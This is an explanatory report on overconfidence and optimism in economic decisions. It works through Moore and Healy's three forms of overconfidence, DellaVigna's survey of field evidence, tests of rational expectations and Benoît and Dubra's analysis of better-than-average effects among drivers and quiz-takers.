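# Overconfidence and Optimism in Economic Decisions

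## What do economists mean by overconfidence and optimism?

Economists use "overconfidence" and "optimism" to describe kinds of mistaken belief. An overconfident person overrates her own ability or is too sure of what she knows. An optimistic person overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Psychologists documented much of this first. Economists took an interest because such beliefs should affect people's decisions about money and work, such as which contracts they sign, whether they open a business, and how often they trade shares.

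### The standard model and a wrong belief

Economists usually start from a model in which a person asks how good each possible action would be in every situation that might arise, and how likely each situation is. DellaVigna (2009), in *Psychology and Economics*, a survey of evidence from outside the laboratory, writes this model for many periods, with a discount factor that gives later periods less weight. For a single period it comes down to choosing the action x that makes this sum as large as possible:

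Σ p(s) · U(x | s)

Here s is a state of the world, such as the business succeeding or failing, and p(s) is the chance of that state. U(x | s) is the utility of action x in that state, meaning how much the person values its result.

Suppose Ana is thinking of opening a café. Success would leave her $100,000 better off than her present job and failure $60,000 worse off, and she cares only about the money. The true chance of success is 30%, so on average she would lose $12,000 (0.3 × 100,000 − 0.7 × 60,000) and should keep her job. But Ana believes the chance is 50%, so she expects an average gain of $20,000 and opens the café. She would have made the same decision with any belief above 37.5%.

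Ana's only error is to use a belief p̃(s) that differs from p(s); her arithmetic and her wish to earn more are sound. DellaVigna classifies this kind of error as a nonstandard belief. He distinguishes it from nonstandard preferences, where U or the discounting takes an unusual form, and from nonstandard decision making, where a person uses rules of thumb or responds to how a choice is worded.

### Three forms of overconfidence

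*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) pointed out that researchers had been using the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. A student who gets three of ten quiz questions right could make all three in judging her performance.

Overestimation is the belief that one's ability, performance or chance of success is higher than it is. For example, someone who answers three questions correctly but thinks she got five right overestimates her score by two.

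Overplacement means overestimating one's performance relative to others. Suppose a student thinks she got five questions right and a randomly chosen classmate got three, when she actually got three and the classmate got four. She believes she is two ahead when she is one behind. Moore and Healy measure overplacement by subtracting the real gap from the believed one, which here gives 2 − (−1) = 3. They subtract the real gap because some people really are better than others, so a student who scores nine and thinks she beat the class may be right.

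Overprecision means being too certain of one's estimates. Suppose a student thinks there is a 90% chance that she scored four, five or six out of ten on a quiz, but she actually scored three. One miss is weak evidence of overprecision, because someone whose 90% ranges are exactly right still misses one time in ten. But if she gives such ranges for twenty quizzes and only ten contain her score, she is overprecise. Moore and Healy report that when people give 90% ranges for factual questions, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

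These errors need not occur together. If the student guesses five and scores three, as before, but thinks the classmate got seven, she still overestimates herself by two. But she underplaces herself by one, because she believes she is two behind when she is only one behind. She could instead be far too certain that she did badly, which would combine overprecision with underestimation.

Published work often blurs the distinction between overestimation and overprecision. By Moore and Healy's count, roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. About three quarters of the overestimation studies asked people how sure they were of single answers. A person who is too sure that she got a question right both overestimates her performance and overstates the precision of her knowledge, so her error fits either category. Santos-Pinto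 and de la Rosa (2020), in *Overconfidence in Labor Markets*, a survey chapter, cite physicians who were 88% confident in diagnoses of pneumonia that proved right 20% of the time. They list this as overprecision, but it is equally an example of doctors overestimating their skill at diagnosis.

Being overconfident in one task does not make someone an overconfident person in general. Li (2024) tested people on baseball forecasts, visual puzzles and guesses of body weight. Overestimation and overplacement were not stable from task to task, though overprecision may have been, depending on how people were asked. A person's error on a laboratory quiz is therefore weak evidence about her error in judging a business plan.

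### Optimism, and errors in the other direction

Optimism means assigning too high a chance to good outcomes, whether or not they depend on one's own ability. Ana's 50% might come from overrating her cooking, which is overestimation as well as optimism. It might also come from too favorable a view of next year's rents, which she can't influence. Optimism is easiest to distinguish from overconfidence when nobody controls the event.

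Heger and Papageorge (2015), in *We Should Totally Open a Restaurant*, reserve the word optimism for that narrower case, and they built an experiment to separate it from overconfidence. Their 125 subjects looked at computerised jars of black and white balls and stated the chance of drawing white. The experimenters paid for accuracy throughout and varied the rest:

- In the baseline condition, subjects had nothing at stake except the payment for accuracy.
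- In the payment condition, white balls also improved the subject's chance of a $10 prize. The jar had not changed, so a higher stated chance of white was optimism.
- In the performance condition, there was no such prize, but the experimenters added a white ball for each IQ question the subject answered correctly, without saying whether the answer was correct. Take a subject who starts with one white and one black ball and gives a wrong answer that she is sure is right. She will put the chance of white at two in three when it is one in two. That is overestimation.
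- In the combined condition, both features applied, as they do when someone opens a restaurant.

The two biases tended to appear in the same people, and both helped to explain beliefs in the combined condition. Leaving optimism out of the analysis misclassified 30% of the observations as overconfident or underconfident. That figure is specific to the jar experiment and would not carry over to real restaurants. The experiment does show why it is hard to interpret the beliefs of founders and chief executives, who always work in the combined condition.

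People can also be underconfident. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which students gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Since one of the two has to win, the average should have been close to 50%. People also tend to underestimate their own scores on easy quizzes, and many overestimate unlikely dangers such as dying in the coming year. Underprecision is the only form of underconfidence that researchers rarely see.

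DellaVigna doubts that underconfidence matters much for economics. He argues that people end up in work they find easy, and that running a company probably seems easy to someone who does it every day. But this argument applies only to how people rank themselves against others, because easy tasks produce underestimation as well as overplacement. Sorting of this kind would give us managers who rank themselves too high and expect too little of their own results.

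### The benchmark of rational expectations

Calling a belief wrong requires a standard, and economists mostly use rational expectations, an idea that John Muth proposed in the early 1960s. Thomas Sargent, in the encyclopedia entry on Econlib, explains that people with rational expectations do make forecasting errors, but that the errors do not persistently fall on one side. D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2020), in *Rationalizing Rational Expectations*, give the formal version:

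ψ = E[Y | I]

A person's forecast ψ equals the true average of the outcome Y given her information I. This condition allows people to know different things and to be ignorant of a great deal.

A single bad outcome therefore does not show that the earlier belief was wrong. Suppose Ben opens a café on a better street, where the chance of success is 40%, and he believes it is 40%. If his café fails, as six in ten such cafés do, his belief was still correct. Likewise, Ana's café may succeed even though her 50% estimate was too high.

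Evidence has to come from many cases. Suppose a hundred founders each put their chance of success at 50% and only thirty succeed. If their estimates were right and their outcomes were independent, a result this poor would occur less than once in ten thousand times. But outcomes are often not independent. An unforeseeable recession can close many cafés at once, and D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues note that a shared shock like this can pull average outcomes away from average beliefs even when everyone's expectations were rational.

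Averages can also mislead in the opposite way, because some people's excessive optimism can cancel out others' excessive pessimism. If forecasts are rational, each outcome is the forecast plus luck, so outcomes should be at least as spread out as forecasts. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues tested this using a New York Fed survey of American household heads' expectations about their earnings. The expectations were about right on average, so a simple comparison of averages found no problem, but the fuller test rejected rational expectations at the 1% level. It also rejected them for people without a college degree, though not for college-educated workers.

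For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a firm survives, the spread adds no information, so the test only compares averages. A group with equal numbers of optimists and pessimists would pass it, unless the researcher could match each person's forecast to that person's result.

Some economists also assume that people know the true probabilities. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, considers this usually implausible. A young person estimating how much a degree would raise her pay faces the same problem as labour economists, who still disagree about the answer. So one person's subjective probability p̃ may differ from the true probability p simply because she has little information. Describing people as overconfident or optimistic is a stronger claim, because it means that their errors lean in a predictable direction.

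### Why beliefs and preferences must be told apart

A belief is the chance a person assigns to an event. Preferences are what she wants, including her tastes for risk, early rewards and being in control. Both enter the sum at the start of this section, and either can change her decision.

Clara faces the same odds and payoffs as Ana, and she knows her chance of success is 30%. But being her own boss is worth $15,000 to her, whether or not the café succeeds. This turns her expected loss of $12,000 into a net gain of $3,000, so she opens a café too. Someone who sees only that both cafés opened cannot tell which owner is mistaken. More generally, Manski points out that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations.

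The difference determines which remedy would help. If Ana learns the true odds and accepts that they apply to her, she drops the plan and saves an average of $12,000. Clara already knows the odds. A regulation that stopped both from opening would save Ana the same $12,000 but cost Clara the equivalent of $3,000, so its total benefit would exceed its total cost only if there were more than one Ana for every four Claras. When nobody knows the ratio, information is the safer remedy because it doesn't harm Clara. The standard approach to policy evaluation, as Bernheim and Taubinsky describe it, assumes that people always choose what is best for them, so it treats people like Ana as if they were like Clara.

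Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, illustrate the problem with coin flips. After three heads in a row, a person prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. If the coin is fair, she gives up $2.50 on average. When she has seen no earlier flips, she takes whichever bet pays more on average. The natural reading is that she thinks tails is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy, and that she would do better betting on a fresh coin. But she might instead enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads, in which case there is no mistake to correct.

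Kőszegi and Rabin concede that a person's choices can always be explained as rational by assuming the right tastes. They prefer to explain bets on tails after heads as a mistake because that explanation makes predictions in advance, whereas a taste for tails after heads has to be assumed after seeing the bets. Their argument is persuasive for coin bets but weaker for opening a café, because wanting to be one's own boss is an ordinary wish.

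What people want can also influence what they believe. Caballero and López-Pérez's review, *Modelos económicos del optimismo*, finds abundant evidence that preferences shape beliefs, but much weaker support for the more specific predictions of economic models of optimism. Ana may believe the 50% figure partly because she wants the café. Her belief is still wrong, but she may be slow to accept evidence against it.

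Researchers study overconfidence and optimism with laboratory experiments and field data. In the laboratory they set the odds and know each subject's true score, so they can change one thing at a time, as Heger and Papageorge did with their jars. Field data are records of what people did in ordinary life, such as the contracts they signed or the shares they sold. The stakes are real, but researchers usually cannot observe the true odds or the person's tastes. An error may also be larger or smaller in ordinary life than in the laboratory. DellaVigna expects markets to shrink some errors, because people learn and move into settings that suit them. He expects other errors to grow, because firms can profit from their customers' mistakes and people make choices such as buying a house too rarely to learn from them.

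Economists still disagree about which explanation fits. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (2026) reports that measures of risk tolerance explain little of why entrepreneurship is more common in some countries than in others. The strongest predictor is the share of people who say they have the ability to start a business. That favours beliefs over a taste for risk, but the evidence is a correlation. In a country with many founders, more people may have acquired the ability and be right to say so.

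The rest of this report covers what researchers have found about overconfidence and optimism in economic decisions, how they detect wrong beliefs, and whether the behaviour they attribute to wrong beliefs really comes from beliefs.

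## What did DellaVigna's 2009 survey conclude about wrong beliefs?

By the 2000s, researchers had run many laboratory experiments in which people overrated their skills or misread random sequences, but it was less clear how much such errors matter when people sign contracts, save or invest. DellaVigna concluded in his 2009 survey that most of the errors important in the laboratory also affect economic decisions outside it, and that three kinds of wrong belief help to explain puzzling behaviour by consumers, managers and investors.

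### The survey's plan and limits

The survey is organized by the three classes of departure from the standard model. Under preferences, DellaVigna covers self-control, attitudes to risk and concern for other people. Under beliefs, he covers overconfidence, the "law of small numbers" (expecting a short sequence to look like a long one) and projection bias (expecting future tastes to resemble present ones). Under decision making, he covers framing, limited attention, long menus, social pressure and emotions. For each topic he describes a laboratory experiment, gives a simple model if there is one, and then assesses the field evidence. He later discusses how firms, employers, investors and politicians respond to other people's errors.

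DellaVigna admits that the classes overlap, which matters for beliefs. People with present bias give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards, against their own earlier plans. Naivete means underestimating how strong that bias will be in the future. DellaVigna calls this wrong belief a form of overconfidence, but he presents most of the evidence for it under preferences. The section on preferences is about 23 pages long, and the section on beliefs is about six.

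DellaVigna acknowledges the survey's limits. Its coverage is selective, describing a few papers on each error in some detail. It gives little space to marketing and covers only part of behavioural finance, for which he refers readers to a survey by Nicholas Barberis and Richard Thaler. It also leaves out errors documented only in the laboratory. This selection can show that an error occurs in real markets, but it is a poor guide to how common the error is, because he did not count the studies for and against.

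### What overconfidence helps to explain

DellaVigna uses "overconfidence" for overrating one's performance in tasks that need ability, including the precision of one's information. That definition combines overestimation with overprecision, and some of his examples are really overplacement or optimism. He credits overconfidence with helping to explain four groups of findings:

- Consumers choose health-club contracts and credit cards that suit them badly, and employees stay with whatever retirement-savings arrangement their employer has set as the default. Here people overrate their future self-control.
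- Chief executives make mergers that destroy value, and companies invest more when they have more cash. Here managers overrate their own ability.
- Companies pay ordinary employees partly in stock options. Here employees expect too much of their employer, which is closer to optimism, since one employee has little effect on a large firm's value.
- Investors trade too much, and stock returns follow two patterns that are hard to explain with rational investors. Here people overrate the precision of what they know.

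DellaVigna reports an explanation by Kent Daniel, David Hirshleifer and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam for momentum, in which recent rises in stock prices tend to continue for a while, and long-term reversal, in which they later unwind. Investors who overrate their private information react to it too strongly and push the price too far. As more information arrives, they give more weight to whatever agrees with their view, so they become still more confident and push the price further. Eventually public information brings the price back to what the company is worth.

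In the laboratory, overconfidence is more common when feedback is noisy and when people have an illusion of control, meaning they think they influence an outcome more than they do. DellaVigna therefore expects it among investors, because stock returns are noisy feedback, and among managers, who are prone to the illusion of control. The argument is weaker for health clubs, whose members can easily count how often they went last month.

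DellaVigna cites a laboratory study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who asked 100 business students ten numerical questions, such as how many eggs the United States produced in 1965. The students gave ranges that they were supposed to be 98% certain contained the answer. About 980 of the 1,000 ranges should have been right, but only 574 were. He also cites an entry game in which more people competed for prizes when winning depended on skill than when it depended on luck.

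DellaVigna put two reservations in footnotes. One concerns Ola Svenson's finding that 93% of subjects rated their driving skill above the median. Each driver may define good driving to suit herself, with cautious drivers valuing caution and fast drivers valuing quick reactions. DellaVigna says later studies dealt with this objection, but he does not describe them.

The other reservation concerns hard tasks. Justin Kruger found that people rank themselves too high at easy tasks such as driving and too low at hard ones such as playing the piano. He thinks they notice how easy or hard a task is for them and forget that others find it so too. DellaVigna replies in the same footnote that people mostly end up in work they find easy. He added the reservation during revision, since the 2007 working paper does not contain it.

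### The law of small numbers

DellaVigna explains this error with a model by Matthew Rabin, in which a person sees independent draws, like coin tosses, but treats them as balls drawn from an urn without replacement. Suppose that a mutual fund's return each year is equally likely to be Up or Down, whatever happened before. After two Ups, the chance of a third is still one half. But Rabin's investor imagines an urn that began with five Up and five Down balls. She thinks three of the remaining eight are Up, so she puts the chance at 3/8, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

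Dek Terrell found field evidence for it in New Jersey's pick-three-numbers lottery, where a number pays more when fewer people have bet on it. Numbers that had won one or two weeks earlier paid 33% more than the average number. If the prize pool was the same size, players had bet about a quarter less money on them. Every number has the same chance of winning, so players who avoided recent winners accepted a lower expected payoff. A player might simply prefer numbers that hadn't won recently, as Kőszegi and Rabin's coin bettor might enjoy betting on tails, but she would be giving up about a quarter of her expected winnings.

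The same model gives a different result when the person does not know the odds. Suppose that half of all funds have good managers and half have poor ones. A good manager's urn holds seven Up balls and three Down, and a poor manager's holds three Up and seven Down. Each ball goes back after the draw. A fund then has three Ups in a row. An investor who reasons correctly uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and puts the chance of a good manager at:

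0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 0.927

The biased investor also uses Bayes' rule, but she thinks the balls do not go back. There are 720 ways to draw three balls in order from an urn of ten. By her reckoning, 210 of them give three Ups if the manager is good, but only 6 do if the manager is poor. She therefore puts the chance of a good manager at:

210 / (210 + 6) ≈ 0.972

The investor underestimates the chance that a poor manager will have three good years in a row, putting it at 0.8% when it is 2.7%. She therefore reads too much into the streak, an error DellaVigna calls overinference.

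He then works out what each investor expects next, assuming that the biased investor thinks the urn refills after three draws. She puts the chance of a fourth Up at 0.689, which is higher than the correct 0.671. Her estimate would be too low instead if she thought the same urn was still in use. A good manager would then have four Up balls left among seven and a poor manager none, so she would put the chance at about 0.556. The model can therefore produce investors who expect streaks to continue or to end, so a researcher has to settle when the urn refills before looking at the data.

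The field evidence on overinference comes mostly from investors. Shlomo Benartzi ranked companies by their share performance over ten years and found that employees had put 10.4% of their retirement savings into their employer's shares in the worst-performing fifth, compared with 39.7% in the best-performing fifth. The companies whose employees invested most did worse over the following year, so the employees were not acting on good information. Brad Barber, Terrance Odean and Ning Zhu found that the average stock bought by individual investors had beaten the market by more than 60% over the previous three years. Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler found that stocks with very good returns over three years trailed past losers by 25 percentage points over the next three.

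Momentum and reversal in stock returns are weak evidence for overconfidence in particular, because they have other possible explanations. Nicholas Barberis, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny derive both patterns from a version of the law of small numbers. Investors in their model at first expect good news to reverse, so they react too little and the price rises slowly. After a long run of good news, they decide it is a trend and react too much. DellaVigna notes that limited attention could also explain both patterns.

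### Projection bias

People with projection bias know that their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to be delivered a week later, in the late afternoon. Of those who chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry, 78% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 42% of those who chose just after lunch.

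People also underestimate how well they will adapt to events. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas to predict their happiness with and without tenure, on a scale from 1 to 7. The predictions averaged 5.9 with tenure and 3.4 without it. Among people whose cases the university had already decided, those with tenure averaged 5.2 and those without it 4.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. DellaVigna cautions that these are only survey answers.

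George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Rabin turned the idea into a formula. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger or the weather. A person in state s′ today predicts her utility in a future state s as:

û(c, s) = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 a shopper correctly predicts how she will feel, and at 1 she expects to feel exactly as she does now. Suppose a parka will be worth $50 to her over the coming winter, but would be worth $150 if every day were as cold as today. If α is 0.5, she expects it to be worth $100 and buys it for $80. If the weather is back to normal when the parka arrives, she may well return it.

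Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang looked for this pattern in two million catalogue orders for cold-weather clothing. If shoppers predict correctly, cold weather on the day of the order should not make returns more likely. It might even make them less likely, since cold days tend to follow one another and the buyer would soon use the item. Conlin and his co-authors found instead that a fall of 30°F on the day of the order, for example from 40°F to 10°F, raised the average return rate by 3.96 percent. They fitted the formula to the data and estimated α at about 0.5, which means shoppers' predictions lay roughly halfway between their present and future tastes.

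DellaVigna points out that shoppers would behave the same way if they wrongly expected a very cold winter, in which case they would be mistaken about the weather rather than their tastes. A footnote in the published survey raises a more serious objection. Cold days may attract less committed buyers, who are more likely to return things, so returns could rise even if everyone predicted correctly. The effect on returns is therefore better established than the estimate of α, which depends on projection bias being the right explanation.

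### Five kinds of field evidence

In the 2007 working paper, DellaVigna included a section on methods that he left out of the published survey. He sorted field studies into five kinds:

- In menu-choice studies, researchers observe which contract a person picked and how she then used it. If a gym charges either a flat fee L or a price p per visit, a member who wants to pay as little as possible should take the flat fee only if she expects at least L/p visits. He and Ulrike Malmendier used this reasoning in their health-club study. The method is simple but has low power, because people with wrong beliefs can still pass the test.
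- In natural experiments, researchers compare behaviour before and after a change that they did not arrange. His closest example to a belief study is Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's work on a company that changed the default in its retirement plan. These studies record real decisions, but whatever caused the change may also have affected the outcome.
- In field experiments, researchers assign people to groups at random. Lawrence Ausubel studied randomised credit-card offers in this way. Random assignment makes causes clearer, but it is costly and hard to arrange in some important markets.
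- In correlational studies, researchers relate a sign of some trait to behaviour. Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate related a sign of overconfidence in chief executives to mergers. The sign may pick up something else, such as inside information.
- In structural studies, researchers estimate the parameters of a complete model, as Conlin and his co-authors did with α. This gives a number for the size of the error, but the number depends on every assumption in the model.

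None of the five consists of asking people what they believe. In each of these studies the researcher infers a belief from an action.

### Firms' responses as indirect evidence

DellaVigna also looks for evidence in how firms behave. If a contract would make little sense for customers with correct beliefs but is profitable when customers make a particular mistake, its existence is indirect evidence of the mistake. He expects firms to make fewer mistakes than their customers because firms can specialise, hire consultants and learn from large amounts of data, and because they face competition.

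DellaVigna's main example is his model with Malmendier of how firms price goods for people with present bias. If the effort comes first and the benefit later, as with exercise, a firm with naive customers charges less per visit than the visit costs it. These customers overestimate how often they will come, so they are willing to pay a high flat fee. The firm also prices visits below cost when customers fully understand their present bias, because they want low prices that will push them to exercise. This kind of contract is therefore evidence of present bias but not of mistaken beliefs about it. To separate the two explanations, he relies on surveys of how often gym members expected to go and on records of contract renewals.

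In these models, firms offer contracts that help customers who understand their own self-control problems, but the contracts they offer customers with wrong beliefs tend to make the effects of those beliefs worse.

The argument also depends on firms being good at maximising profit, and the survey's own evidence that chief executives are overconfident casts some doubt on this. DellaVigna allows for exceptions where managers' interests differ from their shareholders', and he adds that even a biased firm gains by responding to its customers' errors. His later work with Matthew Gentzkow, which he reports in the handbook chapter *Structural Behavioral Economics* (2018), gives more reason for doubt. They found that American retail chains charge nearly the same prices in rich and poor areas, and they estimate that this costs the chains about 8% of their profits. They suspect that managers are slow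 to experiment. If firms forgo that much profit, the form of a contract may reflect habit as much as customers' mistakes.

### Elicited beliefs, and the 2018 chapter

The survey contains little evidence from asking people what they believe. Stated beliefs appear mainly in the laboratory examples, such as Svenson's drivers and Alpert and Raiffa's students. In the field evidence, they appear in one sentence on health-club surveys and indirectly in Google's internal prediction markets, where employees bet on the company's future. Five years earlier, Manski had argued for measuring expectations directly. The survey is strongest where DellaVigna weighs a finding against rival explanations, such as the possibility that chief executives have inside information. It is weaker on whether the people in the studies held the beliefs he ascribes to them. He was also reviewing some of his own work, including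 the health-club study.

The 2018 chapter is about structural estimation, and wrong beliefs have a larger role in its argument. DellaVigna starts from Madrian and Shea's finding that participation in a retirement plan rose from about 45% to about 90% when the company began to enrol employees automatically. He asks why so many had not signed up by themselves, given that the employer added 50 cents to each dollar saved. In his example a worker would save $6 a day, so each day of delay costs her $3 in lost contributions. He compares three kinds of worker by how much trouble signing up would have to be, in dollars, to explain a delay:

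| Worker | Trouble needed to explain the delay |
|---|---|
| 30-year-old with no present bias | More than $13,835, or she signs up at once |
| Present bias, correct beliefs about it | About $350 for a delay of 30 days |
| Present bias, fully naive | More than $6, and she may delay indefinitely |

The last two workers have the same present bias, counting later costs and benefits at 80% of their value, and differ only in their beliefs. The worker with correct beliefs knows that she will be tempted to put the task off again tomorrow, so she cannot count on a short delay. The naive worker is sure each day that she will do it the next day. In this calculation, present bias explains long delays only when combined with a wrong belief. DellaVigna adds that naivete fits the evidence of excessive optimism in other areas.

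DellaVigna then shows that the result is sensitive to how much the trouble of signing up varies from day to day. If it ranges evenly from $40 to $60, the naive worker never signs up. If it ranges evenly from $0 to $100, she has about an 18% chance of signing up on any given day, so she will almost certainly have done it within a month. The average is $50 in both cases. Researchers therefore need to know how much the trouble varies, which is hard to find out, before they can infer naivete from the delay.

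DellaVigna also notes that structural models that assume people are fully naive are usually much easier to estimate and seem to be an acceptable approximation in several settings. Researchers may therefore assume naivete for convenience, so their use of the assumption is not evidence about what people believe.

One study in DellaVigna's survey comes closer to recording a stated belief, because it reports what people said they would do. James Choi and colleagues studied a company that offered its employees a one-hour class on personal finance. Everyone in the class who was not yet in the retirement plan said they intended to start saving, but only 14% did, compared with 7% of similar employees who had not attended. DellaVigna uses these figures to show that education has a weak effect compared with changing the default. They also suggest that people overestimate how likely they are to act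 on their plans, although employees who have just taken a class on saving may feel obliged to say they will save.

Beliefs can complicate a study even when the researcher states the odds. In the laboratory studies of lotteries that DellaVigna reviews, people on average treat a 1% chance as if it were about 6%. If people generally overweight small chances in this way, a small chance of a large payment should motivate them more than a certain small payment of the same average value. He reviews five studies that offered people one or the other for completing a task, such as returning a survey. In four of them, the small chance motivated people less. After seeing the results, he suggested that participants may not have trusted the stated odds and so believed that their chance of being paid was lower.

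## If most people rate themselves above average, must some of them be wrong?

The best-known evidence of overplacement is Ola Svenson's 1981 study of drivers. Svenson asked 81 people in the United States and 80 in Sweden to compare their driving with that of the others in the experiment. Each person chose one of ten equal bands, from the worst tenth of the group to the best. The 93% that DellaVigna quoted is the share of Americans who put their skill above the median, which divides a group in half. Among the Swedes it was 69%. For safety, the figures were 88% for the Americans and 77% for the Swedes. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study online with 1,203 American drivers. Of those who used Svenson's ten bands, 91% placed themselves above the median for skill and 93% for safety.

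Some of them must be wrong if they all use the same standard, since only half of a group can be above its median. Many psychologists have treated this pattern, which they call the better-than-average effect, as proof that some people are wrong. But DellaVigna suggested in a footnote that drivers may define good driving to suit themselves, which would explain part of the effect. *Who Are You Trying to Fool?*, a blog post about Svenson's study, attributes a good deal of the effect to such differences. People overplace themselves much less when they estimate their rank on an IQ test they have all taken. Boasting is a weaker explanation, because much of the overplacement remains when people are paid for accuracy.

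In *Overconfidence?*, the economists Benoît and Dubra (2007) raised a more basic objection. Even if all drivers agree on what good driving is and answer honestly, most of them can rank themselves above the median without anyone reasoning badly.

### How 60% of drivers can rightly feel above average

Benoît and Dubra imagine a population with equal numbers of high-skilled, medium-skilled and low-skilled drivers. In any year, a high-skilled driver never causes an accident, a medium-skilled driver has a 40% chance of causing one, and a low-skilled driver has an 80% chance. Nobody knows her own type at first. With 90 drivers, the first year goes like this on average:

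| Type | Drivers | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| High skill | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Medium skill | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Low skill | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 90 | 54 | 36 |

A driver who has had no accident knows she is one of the 54. Thirty of them are high-skilled, so she has a 5/9 chance of being in the top third. Her chance of an accident next year is 2/9, or about 22%, compared with 40% for all drivers. She and the other 53, who make up 60% of all drivers, are right to think themselves better than average.

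Six of the 54 are low-skilled but have been lucky. Each gives herself a 5/9 chance of being in the top third, which is the right figure for someone with her record, just as Ben's belief about his café's chances was correct although the café failed. The 36 drivers who had accidents put their chance of being low-skilled at 2/3 and of being high-skilled at zero. Across all 90 drivers, the stated chances average exactly one third for each type, which matches the true population.

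The result depends on drivers being unsure of their skill. If all drivers knew their exact rank, no more than half could rationally place themselves above the median. But when they are unsure, the share can be almost anything below 100%. Suppose that the better half of 100 drivers never cause accidents and that only one driver in the worse half causes one this year. The other 99 each have a 50/99 chance of being in the better half, just over 50%. So 99% of drivers could correctly say they are more likely than not to be above the median.

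A person's ranking of herself is also ambiguous. Benoît and Dubra's later work with the psychologist Don Moore gives the example of a woman who has never taken an IQ test. She thinks she has a 45% chance of an IQ of 80, a 45% chance of 110 and a 10% chance of 115. The median IQ is 100. She can honestly call herself above average, because she has a 55% chance of being above 100, or below average, because her expected IQ is 97.

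Svenson's ten bands provide more information than the share above the median. Benoît and Dubra show that if people report the rank they think they are as likely to exceed as to fall below, as many as 20% of a rational group can place themselves in the top tenth and 40% in the top fifth. These limits are twice the shares that belong there. The Swedish answers stay within them, but 46% of the Americans placed themselves in the top fifth for skill, which is 26 percentage points above 20% but only six above the limit.

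The same limits give a mixed result for Koppel and colleagues' drivers. At most 60% of a rational group could place themselves in the top three bands. For safety, 71% of the drivers did so, but for skill only 61% did, which is too close to the limit to mean much. If people instead report their expected rank, like the woman who gives her IQ as 97, Benoît and Dubra prove that no pattern of answers can rule out rational beliefs. In *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), the published version of the argument, they concluded that better-than-average data alone cannot show overconfidence.

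### Tests that could reveal a mistake

Researchers can still detect overplacement if they find out how likely people think it is that they rank highly. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, set out three conditions that a group must meet if its members know how ability is distributed and update their beliefs correctly:

- **A limit on how many can be confident.** If a share x of the group give themselves at least a chance q of being in the top y, then qx ≤ y. Suppose seven students out of ten each claim at least a 50% chance of finishing in the top three. If they were right, at least 3.5 of them would finish there on average, which is impossible. Six students could make the claim. They might be the only ones with mathematics degrees and have no idea how they compare with one another.
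- **A correct average.** The chances that people give themselves of being in the top y must average y. If ten students state their chances of finishing in the top half, the average should be 50%.
- **Enough success among the confident.** Of the people who give themselves at least a chance q of being in the top y, at least a share q must actually finish there.

The limit on how many people can be confident is the easiest of the three conditions to satisfy, because any group that meets either of the others also meets it. Its advantage is that researchers can apply it to old studies that did not record people's results.

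Meeting the conditions does not prove that a group is rational. Benoît, Dubra and Moore illustrate this in an earlier paper with ten people about to take a Japanese vocabulary test, one of whom is Japanese and nine of whom know no Japanese. The Japanese speaker will almost certainly finish in the top half, so the other nine are competing for four places and each has a 4/9 chance. Only one person should prefer a bet on finishing in the top half to a 50% chance of the same prize. If three people prefer the bet, two are overconfident, even though a group in which only 30% bet on themselves looks modest.

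### What the tests found

In Benoît and colleagues' first experiment, 129 people recruited through Carnegie Mellon University saw sample questions from an easy quiz of 20 mathematics and logic puzzles. Before taking the quiz, they chose between a bet on their own rank and a draw from a bag of poker chips, either of which could win them $10.

When the bag offered a 50% chance of winning, 74% preferred to bet that they would finish in the top half. This is the usual better-than-average effect, and it doesn't prove that any of them were wrong, because with a 50% bag and a bet on the top half, up to 100% of people could rationally bet on themselves. When the bag offered a 60% chance, 22% of those who had bet on themselves switched to it, which suggests they were not very sure of themselves. Some others switched from the bag to betting on themselves, which the researchers could not explain. In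 total, 64.3% bet on themselves, below the rational limit of 83.3%.

The participants also chose between a 50% chance from the bag and a bet on finishing in the top 30%. 51.9% bet on themselves, below the limit of 60% (0.3 / 0.5). In an earlier paper with the same title, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009) reported these bets from the same 129 people and compared them only with the limits. They could not reject the hypothesis that the participants were rational.

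Comparing the bets with the actual rankings led to a different conclusion. Of the people who bet on being in the top 30%, at least half should have succeeded, but only 32.8% did, barely more than the 30% expected if they had been picked at random. In a rational group, a result this poor would occur less than 1% of the time. Of the people who chose the top-half bet over a 60% chance, at least 60% should have succeeded and 54.9% did, a gap that could easily be luck.

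In the second experiment, Benoît and colleagues measured beliefs more directly by asking 74 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates to state their chance of finishing in the top half of a similar quiz. They used probability matching, a payment rule meant to make honest answers pay best. The average stated chance was 67.2%. It should have been 50%, or a little under 52% because students could choose only even numbers. Of the students who put their chance at 80% or more, 58% finished in the top half. Again, the share of confident students stayed within the limit at every confidence level the researchers checked, so that test alone would not have revealed the error.

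The first experiment also provides some evidence about why people overplace themselves. Half the participants read that the quiz measured intelligence and that intelligent people earn more, live longer and enjoy better health. If people overrate themselves because they want to be good at something, these participants should have bet on themselves more often. They did not, though they scored worse, averaging 16.6 correct answers compared with 18 for the others. This fits the finding that people overrate themselves mainly when the skill is vaguely defined.

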